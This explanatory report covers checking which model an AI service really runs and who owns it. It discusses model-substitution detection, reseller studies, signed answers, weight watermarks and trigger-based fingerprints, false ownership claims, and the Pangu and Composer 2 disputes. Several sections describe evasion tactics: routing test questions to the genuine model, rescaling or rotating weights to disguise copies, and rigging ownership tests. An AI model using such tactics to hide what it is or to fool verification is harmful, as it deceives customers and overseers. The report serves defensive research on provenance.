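Part of the evidence against the Llama endpoint comes from its billing. Services charge by the token, a piece of text, and model families split text into tokens differently. The endpoint billed three test messages as 20, 43 and 24 input tokens, the same counts as at providers of Gemma 4. Other providers of Llama 4 Maverick billed them as 15, 40 and 21. When asked for its name three times, the model answered "Gemma 4" twice. The provider told Parikh that it was serving Meta's official release but did not address the token counts. By 20 October, OpenRouter no longer listed the endpoint.

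Parikh suspects that a setting explains the Kimi K2.5 mismatch, because the three other Kimi K2.5 endpoints that gave usable answers were also identified as Kimi K2 when reasoning was turned off. The Mistral endpoint, which is the developer's own service, may be running a newer release under the older name, or the claimed model with 12 tokens of hidden text in front of each message. The DeepSeek endpoint's closest match changed from Qwen to Grok in later runs, so neither identification is reliable.

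Another 18 endpoints matched their claimed model but gave significantly different answers from other providers of the same model. Hidden instructions are one possible reason. When Parikh added a single line such as "You are Ava, a friendly assistant", accuracy fell by 9 to 16 points. Parikh also cites a study in which Model Equality Testing wrongly rejected correctly labeled models 67% of the time when they ran with an added prompt. Parikh's method also always picks one of its 94 models, so it will identify an unfamiliar model as its closest relative among them.

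### Services that cheat only some of the time

A provider can also send just a fraction of requests to a cheaper model, which *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls dilution. If the substitute's answers follow R and a share ε of requests goes to it, the customer sees:

Q = (1 − ε)P + εR

Suppose a service sends one request in ten to the model behind Service 2. Its expected shares of blue, green and red become 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and the distance falls from 0.344 to 0.026. The service would easily pass with a threshold of 0.2. Lowering the threshold enough to catch it would mean rejecting many honest services.

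*API-TAIL* (2026) gets around this by looking for individual answers that the claimed model would hardly ever write. The tester runs that model locally, so the method only works for models with downloadable weights. To score each answer, the tester measures how improbable the text is under the model, subtracts the improbability expected of a typical answer, and divides by the standard deviation. Honest providers use different settings, which tend to move all the scores together, so the tester adjusts for any shift in the whole batch. The tester flags the service if more answers still score above 3 than honest settings would produce.

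On 26 honest endpoints, the test's false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When a tenth of 200 requests were diverted to a substitute model, the chance of detection was at least 69% in 13 of 16 test settings. It was zero in one setting, where the substitute was the previous Qwen release, which was the same size and served from the developer's own platform.

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests closed models with questions about obscure numerical facts at the edge of what a model knows. A model will often repeat the same wrong number for such a fact, while other models give different ones. The test checks whether a service's answers differ from the official service's recorded answers more often than the official service's own repeated answers do. It caught all 155 substitutions by a model in the same price tier or a cheaper one, and raised no false alarms in 16 trials without a substitution.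 In simulations, a version that repeats the questions caught 95% of services that diverted 15% of requests to another model. Fang and colleagues also checked 28 endpoints on six reselling platforms and found 7 inconsistent with the official model.

All of these tests can fail if the provider recognises the questions and sends them to the genuine model. New, ordinary-looking questions make that harder but not impossible.

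### The study of unofficial resellers

Companies such as OpenAI and Google don't sell access to their models everywhere, and some researchers can't afford it where they do. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied unofficial resellers of this access, which they call shadow APIs. They identified 17 of these services used in 187 academic papers. They report that the official terms of service forbid reselling access. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 services, and only one service had a valid corporate registration.

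Between September and December 2025, the team tested eight models at each of three resellers, for a total of 24 endpoints. They used LLMmap, a tool that sends a fixed set of questions to a service and finds the closest model in a reference collection. Eleven endpoints (45.83%) matched a different model from the one advertised. Three more matched the advertised model, but their answers were unusually far from the official ones.

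Errors in the tool are unlikely to explain most of this. In a controlled trial with known models, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases, which would be less than one endpoint in 24. But the trial's honest cases covered only three models, and the 45.83% describes only three popular resellers.

The evidence about which model was answering instead is weaker. The tool identified two resellers' GPT-5 as GLM-4-9B, a small open model, yet both scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a competition mathematics test, where a model that small should do far worse. The tool can only choose from its own collection, so it may have detected a real difference but named the wrong model. In four of the eleven mismatches, the match was a newer or larger model from the same company, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, which would not obviously save money.

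Some resellers did appear to supply the genuine model. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched at all three resellers, at about the same distance as Google's own service. A second test, Model Equality Testing, also found no difference on mathematics questions, but on science questions it found a difference at one of the three.

A service can pass the matching test and still give worse answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash also matched at all three resellers, but its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% there, compared with 84% at Google. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers had switched off or cut back the model's reasoning to save money. If so, the hospital could get the right weights and still get much worse medical answers than from the official service.

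### Asking the provider to sign each answer

Guan (2026), in *AEX*, cites the 45.83% figure and argues that inferring the model from its answers is useful but not enough. To complement such tests, Guan proposes that the provider attach a signed statement to each answer:

1. The customer's software sends a request, ideally with a fresh random number.
2. The provider hashes the request together with the random number, and hashes the answer separately.
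3. The provider signs a statement containing both hashes.
4. The customer recomputes the hashes and checks the signature.

The hashes reveal any change to the answer in transit, and the random number helps reveal when someone resends an old statement. When an answer arrives in pieces, each new hash includes the previous one, so a missing or reordered piece changes the final hash. An intermediary that is allowed to rewrite a request, for example to add a safety instruction, signs a receipt for the change. Guan has built a prototype and tested it locally.

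The signature proves that a particular signer vouched for this answer to this request. As Guan acknowledges, it doesn't prove which weights produced the answer or that there was no hidden prompt, and a dishonest signer's signature proves only that the signer signed. The provider of the supposed Llama 4 Maverick could have put a valid signature on every answer from Gemma 4.

With AEX, the customer therefore has to decide which signers to trust, rather than trusting the answers themselves. This is most useful when the signer isn't the party under suspicion. If customers required OpenAI's signature on every answer sold as GPT-5's, a reseller could not supply one for an answer from GLM-4-9B. OpenAI's signature still wouldn't show that the reseller had permission to sell the answer.

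A provider's own signature would give the hospital a record that the provider can't easily disown, which could help in a dispute over a contract that promised a particular model.

### Valid credentials, different network

Coslett's argument that a software agent's credentials don't identify the model behind it comes from a series Coslett published independently in 2026. The series has 13 numbered papers and several technical notes, including *Agent Identity Is Not Model Identity*. Coslett's company has patent applications and a product for checking running models.

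One of the technical notes reports a direct test of the argument, in which Coslett swapped the model behind a live service in three ways. The ordinary checks relevant to each swap, such as the API key, the program's signed credentials and the list of file hashes, still passed. A check that measured the network's internal activity as it processed an input detected all three swaps, and the system refused the requests. This check took about six seconds each time on one high-end chip.

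A single swap is enough to show that valid credentials can accompany the wrong model. But catching all three swaps is weak evidence that the measurement is reliable, because a method that missed half of all swaps would still catch all three one time in eight.

Coslett also divides the evidence about a model into three kinds. Structural evidence comes from the network's internal computations and can show which specific model is running. Statistical evidence comes from the statistics of the output and can show that a real neural network is answering, but not which one. Functional evidence comes from patterns in the answers to API requests and can show that somebody copied one model from another, though further training can erase this evidence within days or weeks. Coslett used the proof-checking program Coq to prove that, within this framework, none of the three kinds can replace another.

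The proof depends on how the framework defines each kind of evidence, and the framework seems too strict about what API answers can show. Parikh picked the right model out of 94 from 40 one-word answers, which is evidence about a model's identity as well as about copying. Coslett's claim that internal measurements are harder to fake is stronger, because a provider could train a substitute to imitate another model's answers. But customers can't take those measurements themselves, so they have to trust the provider, or someone the provider gives access to, to report the result.

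### Right model, right seller

None of these methods tests whether the provider may sell access to the model. Identity and permission can each be in order or not, which gives four combinations:

| | Provider has permission | Provider lacks permission |
|---|---|---|
| **The named model answers** | Google sells access to Gemini 2.5 Pro | A reseller passes on the real Gemini 2.5 Pro against Google's terms |
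| **A substitute answers** | A host that may run Llama 4 Maverick answers with Gemma 4 | A reseller offers GPT-4o-mini against OpenAI's terms and answers with Qwen2.5-7B |

The examples in the right-hand column are based on the reseller study's results, which suggest but can't prove which model was answering. The Llama example assumes that the host had accepted Meta's licence, which is likely for a company whose business is hosting open models.

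A fingerprint can show which model a service is running but not whether the service is authorised to run it, so Google's service and an unauthorised reseller of the same model would both pass. A contract can show that a service is authorised, but a host advertising Llama 4 Maverick could hold every licence it needed and still answer with Gemma 4.

The bottom-right case also shows that a reseller's permission can depend on which model it runs. Reselling OpenAI's service breaks OpenAI's terms. But if the reseller instead runs Qwen2.5-7B, an openly released model, without using OpenAI's service at all, it may be entitled to do so. The complaint is then that it lied about what it was selling. A lawyer would need to know which model was running before deciding which terms the reseller had broken.

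Zhang and colleagues recommend that anyone checking a reseller run a fingerprint test, an equality test and repeated benchmarks, and then look up the reseller's registration and legal identity. The hospital would learn from the registration whom to sue. It would still have to see the reseller's agreement with the developer, or ask the developer, to find out whether the reseller may sell access to the model.

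## Using fingerprints to prove who owns a model

A developer could answer the f(W) argument by training a mark that identifies it into the weights. The mark would then seem to prove ownership wherever the model went, even on a thief's server. Researchers have designed many schemes of this kind. Because the mark still identifies the developer after the model is sold, it is important to specify exactly what each scheme's check proves.

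### Marks inside the model

The simplest schemes use passive fingerprints, which measure features a model already has. A match suggests that two models share an origin, but it doesn't show which came first. It also doesn't support one party's ownership claim over another's, because anyone with access can take the same measurement. Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *iSeal*, where they argue that several people with access to a model's API could each extract a fingerprint and claim the model.

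A watermark is a feature that the developer adds on purpose. *OVLA* (Fu and Li, 2023) describes two kinds. A static watermark is a message in the weights, so a judge needs the weights to read it. A dynamic watermark is a trained response to unusual inputs, so a judge can test for it through an API. For example, a developer could train an image classifier to answer "cat" whenever a photo has a small yellow square in one corner.

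*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) applied the second idea to models that write text. The publisher makes up ten secret questions, each a jumble of characters from sources such as classical Chinese and Japanese Pokémon names, followed by the word "FINGERPRINT". It then trains the model to answer each with the Japanese word for hedgehog. This takes at most 60 training examples, and for Llama 2 13B it took less than a minute on one chip. The method worked on 11 models, and they still gave the secret answer after further training on other data.

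An ordinary model is unlikely to answer "hedgehog", so that answer is strong evidence that the model descends from one trained on the secret questions, but it doesn't show who trained it. The thief who copied the hospital's model could add a different secret question in a minute. The paper presents putting several fingerprints in one model as a useful feature, and compares it to the MIT licence for open-source software.

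The stolen copy would then respond to both A's questions and the thief's. Firm A's backup would respond only to A's, which suggests that the thief's mark came later. But B's copy also carries only A's mark, although B has owned the model since 1 March. A could give B the secret questions as part of the sale, but A would still know them.

An appendix to the paper analyzes a dispute between two publishers and recommends that a trusted third party hold the secrets. It acknowledges that setting up a fair and transparent third party is often harder than the check itself.

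Fu and Li hide the secret response until someone unlocks it with a key, δ, which is a secret set of changes to the weights that the owner holds. The network treats a marked image like any other when it uses its ordinary weights θ, but gives the secret response when it uses θ + δ. In tests on small image classifiers, the unlocked networks gave that response at least 99.9% of the time, and random guesses at δ all failed. A successful check shows that the claimant has a key that fits this network. A trusted authority issues δ to stop people from designing their own keys, and Fu and Li compare its role to that of a certificate authority.

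Secret questions also stop being secret once someone uses them in court. A thief who hears one can train the model to forget it, or can alter the model's answers on their way out. Xiong and colleagues designed iSeal to withstand this:

1. A registration authority picks a random 32-character key and uses it to generate an encoder, a small network that scrambles text.
2. The owner trains the model to recover the original text from the scrambled version.
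3. In a dispute, the judge scrambles a text from the authority's list, sends it to the suspect service and compares the answer with the original.
4. The judge uses a different text in the next dispute.

The comparison allows for some altered words, and an error-correcting code repairs others. The check succeeded every time on 12 language models, under more than ten kinds of attack. A successful check shows that somebody trained the suspect model, or a model it was derived from, to work with the encoder from a particular registered key.

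There are 16³² possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so two owners will almost certainly never get the same one. Xiong and colleagues treat this as protection against false claims of ownership, but a thief could apply for a new key and train the stolen copy to work with it. In iSeal's registration procedure, an applicant sends a request and gets an encoder back without having to prove that the model is theirs.

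### Weights generated from a private key

Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, ties a model to a key much more tightly, by generating the weights from the key:

W = HKDF(sk, tag)

Here sk is a private key, tag is a fixed label, and HKDF is a standard function that stretches a short secret into a long series of random-looking numbers. The agent's public key also comes from sk. A zero-knowledge proof lets anyone check that the weights came from sk without learning sk. A blockchain stores a hash of the weights, and each later step the agent takes must match that hash and carry a signature made with sk. Suzuki ran such an agent for 2.36 days without a rejected step, and the blockchain rejected a substitute network.

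A successful check shows that one secret key produced both the weights and the signature. A thief who copied only the weights would fail because the weights don't reveal the key, so this check proves more than the AI-ID proof of possession does.

The network is untrained and has 416 fixed, random weights. Training would change the weights, which would then no longer equal HKDF(sk, tag), so the method can't simply be scaled up to a language model.

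Selling the model would also be awkward. If A gave B the private key, A could keep a copy and continue signing. If B chose a new key, the formula would produce different weights, and so a different network from the one B bought. Suzuki leaves keeping the key safe outside the scheme, and treats linking a key to a real person or organisation as a separate question.

### When the accuser chooses the test

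Most schemes for detecting stolen models guard against a dishonest suspect. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied what a dishonest accuser could do, and later work on false claims builds on theirs.

In a typical scheme, the accuser gives the judge a set of test inputs with unusual answers. The judge runs them on the suspect's model and calculates:

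match = tests on which the suspect gives the unusual answer ÷ all tests

If the match is above a threshold, the judge concludes that the suspect copied the accuser's model. An honest accuser uses answers that its own model gives and independent models don't, but a dishonest one looks for images that most models get wrong. Slight changes to a photo can make a classifier give a wrong answer, and the same changes often fool other classifiers built for the same task. The dishonest accuser therefore trains a few models, adjusts photos until all of them give the wrong answer, and registers the result. It can do this before the suspect's model exists, so requiring an early timestamp doesn't help.

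Liu and colleagues surveyed 16 schemes and attacked six of them. Every attack succeeded when the threshold was set between the scores of independent models and those of real copies. One target was Amazon's Rekognition, a commercial service that analyses faces. They didn't know its architecture or training data, but in a test of one well-known watermark scheme, their 100 photos produced a match of 68.4%, above the threshold of 42.4%. They trained two models for a little over an hour each, then prepared the photos in about ten minutes on one chip.

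Raising the threshold doesn't reliably stop false claims. The strictest threshold in the study was the lowest score of any real copy. Even at that threshold, only one scheme resisted the attack, and it failed on Rekognition.

Suspects can protect themselves by training their models on altered photos. In one experiment this cut the match from 94.3% to 32.5%, which is still above one scheme's threshold of 29%. It also lowered the model's accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%, and such training takes 3 to 30 times as long. A more promising defence is for the judge to train some unrelated models and run the accuser's test on them, because the test is worthless if they match too.

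The judge could also choose the test data, so that the accuser can't rig the test. *GROVE* (Waheed, Duddu and Asokan, 2024) does this for graph neural networks, which make predictions about linked items such as papers that cite each other. The verifier gives the accuser's model and the suspect model the same data and compares their internal representations of each item. About 90% of the items matched when one model was a copy, and about 10% when it wasn't. The method caught every copy in the main tests and wrongly flagged between 0% and 3.4% of independent models, depending on the dataset.

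In *FIT-Print*, Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that very easy photos can also produce false matches. Many fingerprints compare two models' answers, and unrelated models look alike on photos so easy that every competent model gets them right with high confidence. For one method, tested on dog breeds, easy photos cut the average distance between independent models from 0.131 to 0.093. Real copies averaged 0.108, so the unrelated models looked closer than the copies did. With another method, the distance fell from 0.177 to 0.114 but stayed above the 0.095 for copies.

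Their solution makes the owner commit to a target. The owner chooses a black-and-white logo of 16 by 16 squares, or 256 bits, and adjusts a set of photos until the model's answers to them spell out the logo. The owner then registers the model, the photos and the logo. To test a suspect, the verifier runs the photos through its model and counts the errors:

bit error rate = wrong bits ÷ 256

An error rate of up to 0.316, or 80 wrong bits, counts as a match. If the bits were coin tosses, the chance of a match would be about one in a billion.

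FIT-Print recognised all 48 copies in the main experiment, including those that had been fine-tuned, pruned or adapted to a new task. It raised no false alarms in 144 comparisons between unrelated models, though these all involved descendants of just four image classifiers. Shao and colleagues tried and failed to cheat their own method by tuning the photos on unrelated models, but they acknowledge that they can't prove every such attack would fail.

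The one-in-a-billion figure applies to coincidental matches. A thief who has the weights could prepare new photos that make the stolen model spell out the thief's logo, and the model would then pass both tests. FIT-Print resolves this by rejecting the later registration, so the result depends on a trustworthy institution that records fingerprints with timestamps. Shao and colleagues admit that no such institution exists yet, and suggest that an intellectual property office or an AI regulator could do this.

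### Two registered claims to one model

The other schemes have the same dependence. Those of Fu and Li and of Xiong and colleagues need an authority to issue keys. Waheed and colleagues require every owner to register a timestamped hash before deploying a model, and their verifier rejects any claim in which the accuser registered after the suspect. They suggest that owners would register to protect themselves against theft, to satisfy regulators or, one day, to get insurance.

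Suppose the thief prepares a fingerprint for the stolen model and registers it on 20 May. The thief and B both claim the model, and both can pass a technical check. If the earliest registration wins, the outcome depends on who else had registered:

| Registrations | Winner under the rule | Owner under the contract |
|---|---|---|
| A on 12 January, the thief on 20 May | A | B |
| A on 12 January, B on 5 March, the thief on 20 May | A | B |
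| B on 5 March, the thief on 20 May | B | B |
| The thief on 20 May, B on 1 June | The thief | B |

A timestamp shows who registered first, provided the registry checked who was applying. It also shows that the model existed by that date, so if A registered it in January, the thief cannot have trained it in April.

It doesn't settle who had the right to register. In the second row, the rule would let A take back a model it had sold. Liu and colleagues, writing in 2023, knew of no model that had a timestamp, so a thief could have registered any existing model first, as in the fourth row.

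The first registrant may never have owned the model. An employee of A could have registered it on 9 January, the day before A finished its paperwork. Or A could have trained it for a client under a contract that gave the client all the rights.

A registry could record the sale in a transfer signed by A, but someone would still have to check that A owned the model before the sale.

### What the law recognises as ownership

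The contract of 1 March gave B whatever rights A had in the weights. In the United States, those rights could rest on copyright, trade secrecy or contract, and each has gaps.

Copyright protects original works by human authors. The Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural* (1991) that hard work alone doesn't make something original, so the cost of training a model doesn't make its weights original. A federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that a machine can't be the author. A's engineers chose the architecture, the data and the training settings, but an algorithm set the individual weights. Courts haven't settled whether the engineers' choices are enough to make the weights a human work. Copyright more clearly covers the program code around the model, at least where people wrote it.

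Trade secret law doesn't require an author. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, the owner must have taken reasonable steps to keep the information secret, and the information must be valuable because others don't have it. Weights on a private server can meet both conditions. If B required the hospital to keep the model confidential, B would have a good case against the thief. But weights that anyone can download are no longer secret. The law also allows competitors to develop the same thing independently, so a false match from a rigged fingerprint test could take away an honest competitor's best defence.

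A contract doesn't require the weights to be original or secret, but it generally binds only the people who agreed to it. B can enforce the licence against the hospital, but the thief never signed one. If copyright does not cover weights, the licences on openly released models may have the same weakness, because someone who gets a copy from a third party may not have accepted the terms.

There appears to be no general public register of title to model weights. The closest equivalent in the United States is the Copyright Office, which records transfers of copyright, and its rules show how a title register differs from a list of timestamps. Suppose firm A sells a copyright to firm B on 1 March and sells it again to firm C on 10 March. If both sales are signed in the United States and the work is registered, B wins if it records its purchase within a month of signing, or later but before C does.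 Otherwise C wins by recording first, but only if it acted in good faith, gave something of value and didn't know about the sale to B.

These rules protect a buyer who records promptly if the seller makes a second deal for the same rights, and they depend partly on how each party got its claim. A thief would have to forge a transfer to record one. The Office doesn't rule on whether documents are valid, so a court would have to deal with the forgery. All of this assumes that copyright covers the weights.

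### The accusation against Huawei's Pangu model

*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, July 2025) accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei had presented Pangu as its own work, trained on 13 trillion tokens. Pangu is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its sub-networks for each piece of text. Developers can make such a model by copying parts of an ordinary one and training the result further, which is called upcycling.

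The accusation rests on a passive fingerprint. Each layer of a language model has four tables of weights, called Q, K, V and O, that control how it relates words to one another. Yoon and colleagues calculated how spread out the numbers in each table were:

σₗ = standard deviation of the weights in layer l

This gives one curve per table, running from the first layer to the last. They then calculated the correlation between Pangu's curves and Qwen's, where 1 means that the curves rise and fall in perfect proportion:

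| Table | Correlation between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|
| Q | 0.867 |
| K | 0.928 |
| V | 0.939 |
| O | 0.973 |
| Average | 0.927 |

Most other pairs among the 12 models compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Models with a known common origin also had very similar curves, including a Qwen mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba had upcycled from an ordinary model. Unlike a digest, the fingerprint still matches after someone shuffles the model's hidden units.

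The result justifies suspicion, but the method has weaknesses. Correlations within the Qwen family reached 0.9, so 0.927 is less exceptional than the comparison with most pairs suggests. Twelve models are also too few to establish how often the test would wrongly flag a model that wasn't copied. Yoon and colleagues cite Pangu's 13 trillion tokens of training as evidence that the fingerprint is durable, but in doing so they assume the common origin they were trying to prove.

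The curves are also easy to manipulate. A standard layer multiplies the outputs of Q by the outputs of K, so doubling every weight (and any bias) in Q and halving those in K leaves the model's answers unchanged, apart from rounding, but moves that layer's point on both curves. A thief could use this to disguise a copy, and a dishonest accuser could use it to make its own Q curve follow a competitor's, although the K curve would then move the other way.

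Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation that month, saying that it had not built Pangu Pro MoE by further training another company's model and that its developers had followed the licences of the open-source code they used. Shared code could explain similarities in design, and perhaps in how training unfolded, but it wouldn't by itself put Qwen's weights into Pangu.

Training records would be better evidence than either the correlation or the denial. Liu and colleagues describe proof-of-learning, in which a developer saves intermediate versions of the model and the data used to train each version into the next, and a judge repeats the training steps. These records aren't conclusive either, because other researchers have forged them with less computation than the original training took.

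Alibaba had released Qwen2.5-14B under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone modify and sell the model if they pass on the licence, keep the required notices and mark the files they changed. So even if Pangu did come from Qwen, Huawei could have had the right to build it. The complaint would then be about missing notices and a misleading account of how Huawei trained the model. Yoon and colleagues also write of "copyright violation", but proving that would require showing both that copyright covers Qwen's weights and that Huawei broke the licence, and even a correlation of exactly 1 wouldn't establish either.

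## The dispute over Cursor's Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

Huawei denied that Pangu came from Qwen, so the question of whether it had followed Qwen's licence stayed hypothetical. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, was accused of building its model Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5 and confirmed it within hours. The dispute then became about whether Cursor had permission to use Kimi K2.5.

### What happened in March

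Cursor launched Composer 2 on 19 March. In *Introducing Composer 2* (2026), the company credited the model's improvement to its "first continued pretraining run", meaning further training of an existing model on a large amount of new text. It didn't name the existing model.

According to VentureBeat, a developer called Fynn soon sent the Cursor program's traffic through a relay that displayed each message, and saw requests for a model called "accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". Anysphere makes Cursor. Kimi K2.5 is a model with openly released weights from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and "rl" is the usual abbreviation for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Cursor quickly blocked this way of reading its traffic.

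VibecodedThis' *Cursor's Composer 2 Is Built on Kimi K2.5, and They Didn't Tell Anyone* reports that a Moonshot employee named Du then wrote that Composer 2's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, was identical to Kimi's. Moonshot staff also questioned whether Cursor had a licence, because it had not asked them for one. They later deleted these posts, deepakness' *Cursor dodged the huge bullet about Kimi K2.5* says. In *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, a thread on Cursor's own forum, a user quoted Moonshot's licence and asked why Cursor had not named the base model.

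Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice-president of developer education, confirmed that Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5. He estimated that about a quarter of the compute used for the final model went into the base and the rest into Cursor's own training. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) quotes co-founder Aman Sanger, who called the failure to mention Kimi "a miss". Robinson said Cursor believed it was following the licence through its agreements with Fireworks AI, which hosts models.

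On 20 March, Moonshot's official account congratulated Cursor and described Cursor's access to Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks as "part of an authorized commercial partnership", in a statement reproduced by the software developer Willison (2026). Cursor's research team later named the base model in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). According to Digital Applied (2026), Cursor named Kimi K2.5 when it launched Composer 2.5.

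### The licence and the private contract

Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 under a modified MIT licence. The standard MIT licence lets anyone use, change and sell software if they keep the copyright notice. Moonshot added a condition for commercial products that use the model or "any derivative works thereof". If such a product has more than 100 million monthly active users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, the company must prominently display "Kimi K2.5" on the product's user interface.

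The condition first appeared with Kimi K2 in July 2025. Maffulli (2025) raised it in *A new kind of badgeware license?*, posted to a mailing list of the Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source licences. "Badgeware" is software whose licence requires anyone using it in a product to show the maker's name.

Cursor was well above the revenue threshold. *Cursor Ships Composer 2* puts the company's annualised revenue at $2 billion in February 2026, or about $167 million a month. Cursor had over a million daily users and probably far fewer than 100 million monthly users, but passing either threshold is enough.

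The condition applies to any derivative work and sets no minimum share of compute, so Robinson's estimate of a quarter doesn't affect it. (Whether heavy retraining also gives a company the original developer's regulatory duties is a separate legal question.) Naming Kimi in a launch post would not satisfy the condition, because the name has to appear in the product. A lawyer could still argue that Composer 2 is not a "derivative work", because the term comes from copyright law, which may not cover model weights.

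A separate contract can change all of this. A public licence is available to everyone, but the rights holder can make a different deal with one company, for example by letting it leave out the name in return for a fee. In this case there was an intermediary. Cursor dealt with Fireworks, which could pass on only the rights that Moonshot had given it. The terms are private, but they could have taken several forms:

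| Possible arrangement | Did Cursor have to display "Kimi K2.5" at launch? |
|---|---|
| Moonshot let Fireworks exempt its customers, and Fireworks exempted Cursor | No |
| Moonshot exempted Fireworks but not its customers | Yes |
| The contract covered access to the model and left the public licence in force | Yes |
| Moonshot agreed after the launch to excuse the missing name | Yes, but Moonshot could no longer complain |

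The statement that Willison reproduces fits all four arrangements, because it confirms that Moonshot had authorised the access but doesn't mention displaying the name. The longer version in VibecodedThis adds that Fireworks' commercial agreements ensured compliance with the licence. That would count against the second and third arrangements, but it is Moonshot's summary of a contract that outsiders can't read.

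The contract would also have to let Cursor modify the model and sell access to the modified version, not just send questions to a hosted model. Cursor's research team describes updating all of the model's weights and sending the changes to Fireworks, which ran the model during reinforcement learning.

VentureBeat concludes that "the use was commercially licensed", but that the product may not originally have met the licence's attribution requirements. Both could be true, since a company can have the right to use a model and still break a condition on how it labels the product.

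### Which evidence answered which question

| Evidence | Does Composer 2 descend from Kimi K2.5? | Who made Kimi K2.5? | Did Cursor have permission? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier in the traffic | Suggests so | Names the model family, not its maker | No evidence |
| Matching tokenizer | Weak support | No evidence | No evidence |
| Cursor's confirmation and technical report | Strong evidence | Supports Moonshot | Cursor's own belief |
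| Moonshot's statement | Strong evidence | Strong evidence | The rights holder's word |

The identifier was a label that somebody at Cursor or Fireworks had typed. It could have been left over from an experiment, though Cursor had no obvious reason to put a competitor's name on its own model. The tokenizer was weaker evidence because developers often reuse an existing tokenizer when they train a new model from scratch. Cursor's confirmation was much stronger evidence because Cursor knew how it had trained the model and the admission was embarrassing.

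Moonshot had publicly released Kimi K2.5 under its own name, and no one else claimed it, so nobody needed a technical test to find out who made it.

The evidence that Cursor had permission is Moonshot's statement. This is good evidence because Moonshot was the party with a reason to complain, but its staff appear not to have known about the arrangement with Fireworks. They correctly recognised their model but couldn't tell whether Cursor was a paying customer or was breaking the licence, and a better fingerprint would not have helped them. deepakness also mentions speculation that Cursor paid only after the posts went viral. There is no public evidence for this, but Moonshot's statement doesn't rule it out because it doesn't say when the agreement was made.

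### How to test descent without a leaked name

A digest would not have revealed the connection, because Cursor's reinforcement learning alone produced new weights, and so a new digest, at every step.

Yet each of these steps changed the model only slightly. Cursor's team could compress the changes from one step into a few gigabytes, while a model with 1.04 trillion weights takes about a terabyte even at one byte per weight. A fingerprint can therefore still detect the relationship.

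In April 2026 Cisco released the Model Provenance Kit, a free tool for tracing a model's origins, and cited Composer 2 as an example of why companies need it. Cisco's accompanying definition treats models as related only if their weights are linked, such as through further training or distillation. The links can form a chain, so a copy of a fine-tuned copy is still related to the original.

The definition also lists eight kinds of similarity that don't count, including a shared architecture, tokenizer or training objective. Open LLaMA, for example, has the same architecture and tokenizer as Meta's Llama 2, but its developers trained it from scratch. Two sizes of Llama 2 don't count as related either, even though Meta owns both. Models can therefore be unrelated under this definition and still have the same owner or licence.

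The tool examines a model at three levels:

1. **Configuration.** It compares the files that describe each model's architecture, such as the number and size of its layers.
2. **Tokenizer.** It measures how much the two vocabularies overlap, but leaves the result out of the verdict. The models StableLM and Pythia, for instance, share a tokenizer without sharing any weights.
3. **Weights.** It calculates five measures of similarity and combines them into one score.

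Two of the five measures use embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the model. One compares the angles between the embeddings of selected tokens, and the other the magnitudes of embeddings across the whole vocabulary. The remaining three compare the small layers that rescale data inside the network, the overall size of the weights in each layer, and a sample of weights from matching layers.

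The angles are useful against disguise. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings u and v is:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) ÷ (|u| |v|)

Rotating the whole space changes the individual numbers in u and v but not the angle between them. This measure would therefore still match after the rotation trick that Glukhov describes, even though that trick would defeat a direct comparison of the weights.

The combined score is a weighted average:

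score = Σ cᵢsᵢ ÷ Σ cᵢ

Here sᵢ is the result of measure i and cᵢ is its importance. If the tool can't calculate a measure, for example because the models have different numbers of layers, it leaves that measure out of both sums. In the documentation for Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit*, a score above 0.75 is a "High-Confidence Match", and one of 0.65 or less is not a match.

The tool can report a "Confirmed Match" for models that Cisco's own definition treats as unrelated. If two configurations match closely enough, it gives this verdict without using the weights score, so separate models that two teams trained from the same configuration file could be reported as a match. The weights score is a better basis for an accusation than the verdict.

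Cisco tested the tool on 55 related pairs of models and 56 unrelated pairs. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) gives the results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Pairs classified correctly | 96.4% |
| Reported matches that were real | 98.1% |
| Related pairs found | 94.6% |

These figures mean the tool missed three relationships and reported one false match. Cisco attributes all four errors to extreme changes, such as distilling a 12-layer model into a 4-layer one, but such changes can explain only the missed relationships, not the false match. The tool found every ordinary fine-tuned or compressed model, including those that a different organisation had released under a new name.

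Accuracy on new models may well be lower, because Cisco used the same 111 pairs to decide how much importance to give each measure.

In *Models don't have passports* (2026), Chang, Shah and colleagues from Cisco and the fingerprinting company VAIL applied the weights score to NVIDIA's Nemotron models. NVIDIA built some of these from Alibaba's Qwen, some from Meta's Llama and some from its own base models. The team found each Nemotron model's 15 closest matches in a catalogue of 184 models, 12.0% of which were Qwen models. Qwen models' average share of the closest matches was 20.9% for the Qwen-based models, 11.9% for those built on NVIDIA's own models and zero for the Llama-based ones.

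Traces of Qwen evidently survived NVIDIA's further training, but the figures are group averages. A share of 20.9% is only about three matches in 15, which would prove little about any single model. Chang and colleagues treat fingerprints as evidence of descent rather than proof of it.

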